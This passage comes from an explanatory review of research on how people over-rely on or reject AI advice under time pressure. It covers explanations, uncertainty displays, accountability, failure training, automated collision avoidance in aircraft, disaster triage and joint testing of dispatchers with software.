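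Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong advice. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the car's specifications, which made them accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. They trusted the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. This trust was reasonable, since agreement does suggest accuracy in many real systems. But participants made no use of disagreement, which could have prompted them to look again.

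Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car and had no deadline. In a real emergency, staff may not read an explanation, and the nursing students mostly followed the prediction even when notes on their screens contradicted it. Explanations may reduce algorithm aversion more than overreliance. For example, extra detail made Israeli officers as willing to act on information from an AI as on information from a colleague.

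### Information without a recommendation

If a display organises the facts but recommends nothing, people have no recommendation to follow blindly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this under time pressure with 35 clinicians trained to treat serious injuries. In 12 simulated cases based on real injured children, the clinicians decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. They heard a report of about a minute and a half for each case and had to answer within 30 seconds of its end.

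In some cases the clinicians had no AI. In others, a display gathered the findings as they came up in the report and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations once the report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

When the AI showed both information and recommendations, clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. When it showed information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could have been due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also have been due to chance. Neither display changed how long clinicians took to decide. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

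| Support | Answers chosen during the report | Answers chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement. In 134 of 408 decisions, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. After a correct recommendation appeared, they changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers chosen during the report were nine points more accurate in the cases with recommendations. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of that gap.

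The clinicians showed little overreliance. They changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice after a wrong recommendation appeared. Most had already decided by the time they saw the recommendation, so its timing worked rather like cognitive forcing. Mastrianni and colleagues note that designers face the same trade-off over timing here as with dispatch alerts.

### Showing how sure the machine is

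The Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, even though a display of uncertainty should let people on a deadline see quickly which advice to check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists showing uncertainty as having no effect, citing one study.

A more conspicuous warning worked better in the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

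The case ratings came from three language models of different families rather than from ChatGPT's own confidence. This was sensible, because the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study were highly confident about every emergency they under-triaged. But the light could still be green if all three models made the same mistake. The trial's design also doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the test score, and the heart-sound trial suggests that an impressive overall figure can make people too trusting. Written cases are weak evidence of whether a dispatcher would heed such a light during a stressful call.

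### Accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision may check more carefully, but experiments have had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when the researchers made them accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing people's responsibility for the final decision did not help. Mosier and colleagues found much the same with pilots.

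Holding people accountable could backfire by adding to the fear of blame that made Canadian judges and lawyers prefer software they doubted. Clinicians in the trauma study worried about the legal consequences of departing from a recommendation, and one junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI during a real case. Employers could reduce that fear by judging staff on whether they checked the evidence rather than whether they agreed with the AI. This would take no time during an emergency, but feeling responsible cannot make a dispatcher more careful when there is no time to check.

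### Training with failures

Telling people that a machine can fail reduces overreliance less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft while doing two other tasks. An automated aid announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it miss faults during training.

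When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures. At the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so most of the first group had learned from one failure. It is much better to learn this in a simulator than on a call about a real patient.

The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found in an earlier experiment that seeing wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely for faults the aid missed. Training should therefore include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. It will still not prevent every error, because a fifth of the students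 who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it.

Seeing an AI fail too often could make trainees reject good advice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Teaching people where an AI tends to fail might be more precise, but it can also mislead them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), this kind of teaching made people better at predicting a language model's failures in ten subjects and worse in four.

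Training has an advantage over most other remedies because it takes place before the emergency. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice. The students in the spacecraft study had to catch faults before conditions became critical, so training helped under some time pressure, but it is unknown whether it would also help people who are afraid.

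### When the machine acts by itself

All these remedies assume that someone has time to judge the advice. A fighter pilot who has passed out in a tight turn, or is watching a target while the ground approaches, has no time to do so. In 2014 the United States Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which has saved more than ten pilots. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control.

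The designers also had to keep the system from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose, so it waits until almost the last moment to intervene, and the pilot can override it.

In airliners, by contrast, the machine issues instructions that the crew usually follows. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they could collide. When the danger is close, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

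On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two stations with some equipment down for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

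At Überlingen, the Russian crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, which was right, so overreliance on the machine was not the problem. The controller did not know what instruction TCAS had given, and German investigators found that the rules for crews were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite. TCAS protects both aircraft only if both crews follow it, so a crew that stops to weigh its instruction also endangers the other plane. In such cases, whether to trust the machine should be decided before the flight.

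These tasks suit automation partly because the goal is narrow and nobody disputes it. Sensors can measure the danger as a height, a speed and a time to impact. Engineers can simulate thousands of near-collisions to test the system across the full range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it has to work. The protection is weaker outside those conditions, for example if the terrain map lacks a new radio mast. A false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary manoeuvre.

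### Why triage after a disaster is different

Rescuers at a train crash have no such agreed goal. With ten victims and two ambulances, they must decide whether to send the most badly injured first or those most likely to survive, and reasonable people disagree about whether a child should go ahead of an adult. A surgeon in Mastrianni and colleagues' study said of trauma care that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data".

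The rescuers also lack information that no sensor at the scene can supply. They may not know who is bleeding internally, how many people are still in the wreckage or which hospital will have a free operating theatre in half an hour. Engineers could simulate thousands of train crashes, but they could not score the results until somebody decided how to weigh one victim's chances against another's. Software can still help by tracking vital signs, counting hospital beds and prompting rescuers to re-examine someone who was stable ten minutes earlier.

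How rescuers think of the software may affect how well they use it. Kennesaw State University describes Rheem's training game, in which a robot gave hints as players sorted the victims of a disaster. Players learned most when they believed a person was controlling the robot. Those who believed it was an AI collaborator were more likely to blame it for failures. Rheem suggests that people expect near-perfect answers from an AI and may ignore it when it gives only a hint, which is often all an adviser can honestly give after a disaster.

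### Testing people and AI together

These remedies work for some people and tasks but not others, so an emergency service cannot assume that one will work for its staff. The researchers who ran the nursing experiment want organisations to test people and AI together before deployment. According to Ohio State University, these tests would include good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because no algorithm is perfect and its users have to cope when it fails. Most of the researchers' projects have had only 20 to 30 participants, which many dispatch centres could manage.

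They also propose that a machine should let people see how its picture of the situation differs from reality, even when it cannot detect the difference. Dispatch software could do this by displaying its transcript of the caller's words. A dispatcher who heard "he isn't breathing" and saw "he is breathing" would know at once why no alert had appeared.

Separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful than one overall score. In the used-car experiment, people who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of its right advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. With explanations and the separate assessments, people accepted 77.4% of the right advice but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The fuller display raised overall accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. But if accepting wrong advice did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the fuller display would do more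 harm than good unless the AI were right at least 81% of the time, and the AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time.

A dispatch centre could run its test on recorded calls, played at normal speed while other calls waited. Some calls would have correct alerts, some would have false alerts, and some would lack an alert they should have had. Dispatchers would also handle similar calls without the software, and the centre would score the software alone. The testers would have to plant errors because good software makes too few. They could then use the software's real error rate to estimate the effect on everyday work.

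Planted errors may make dispatchers more wary, so the centre should repeat the test after some months, when staff are used to software that is usually right. It should also repeat the test after each major update, since most of the doctors in the heart-sound trial did not notice that their AI had got worse.
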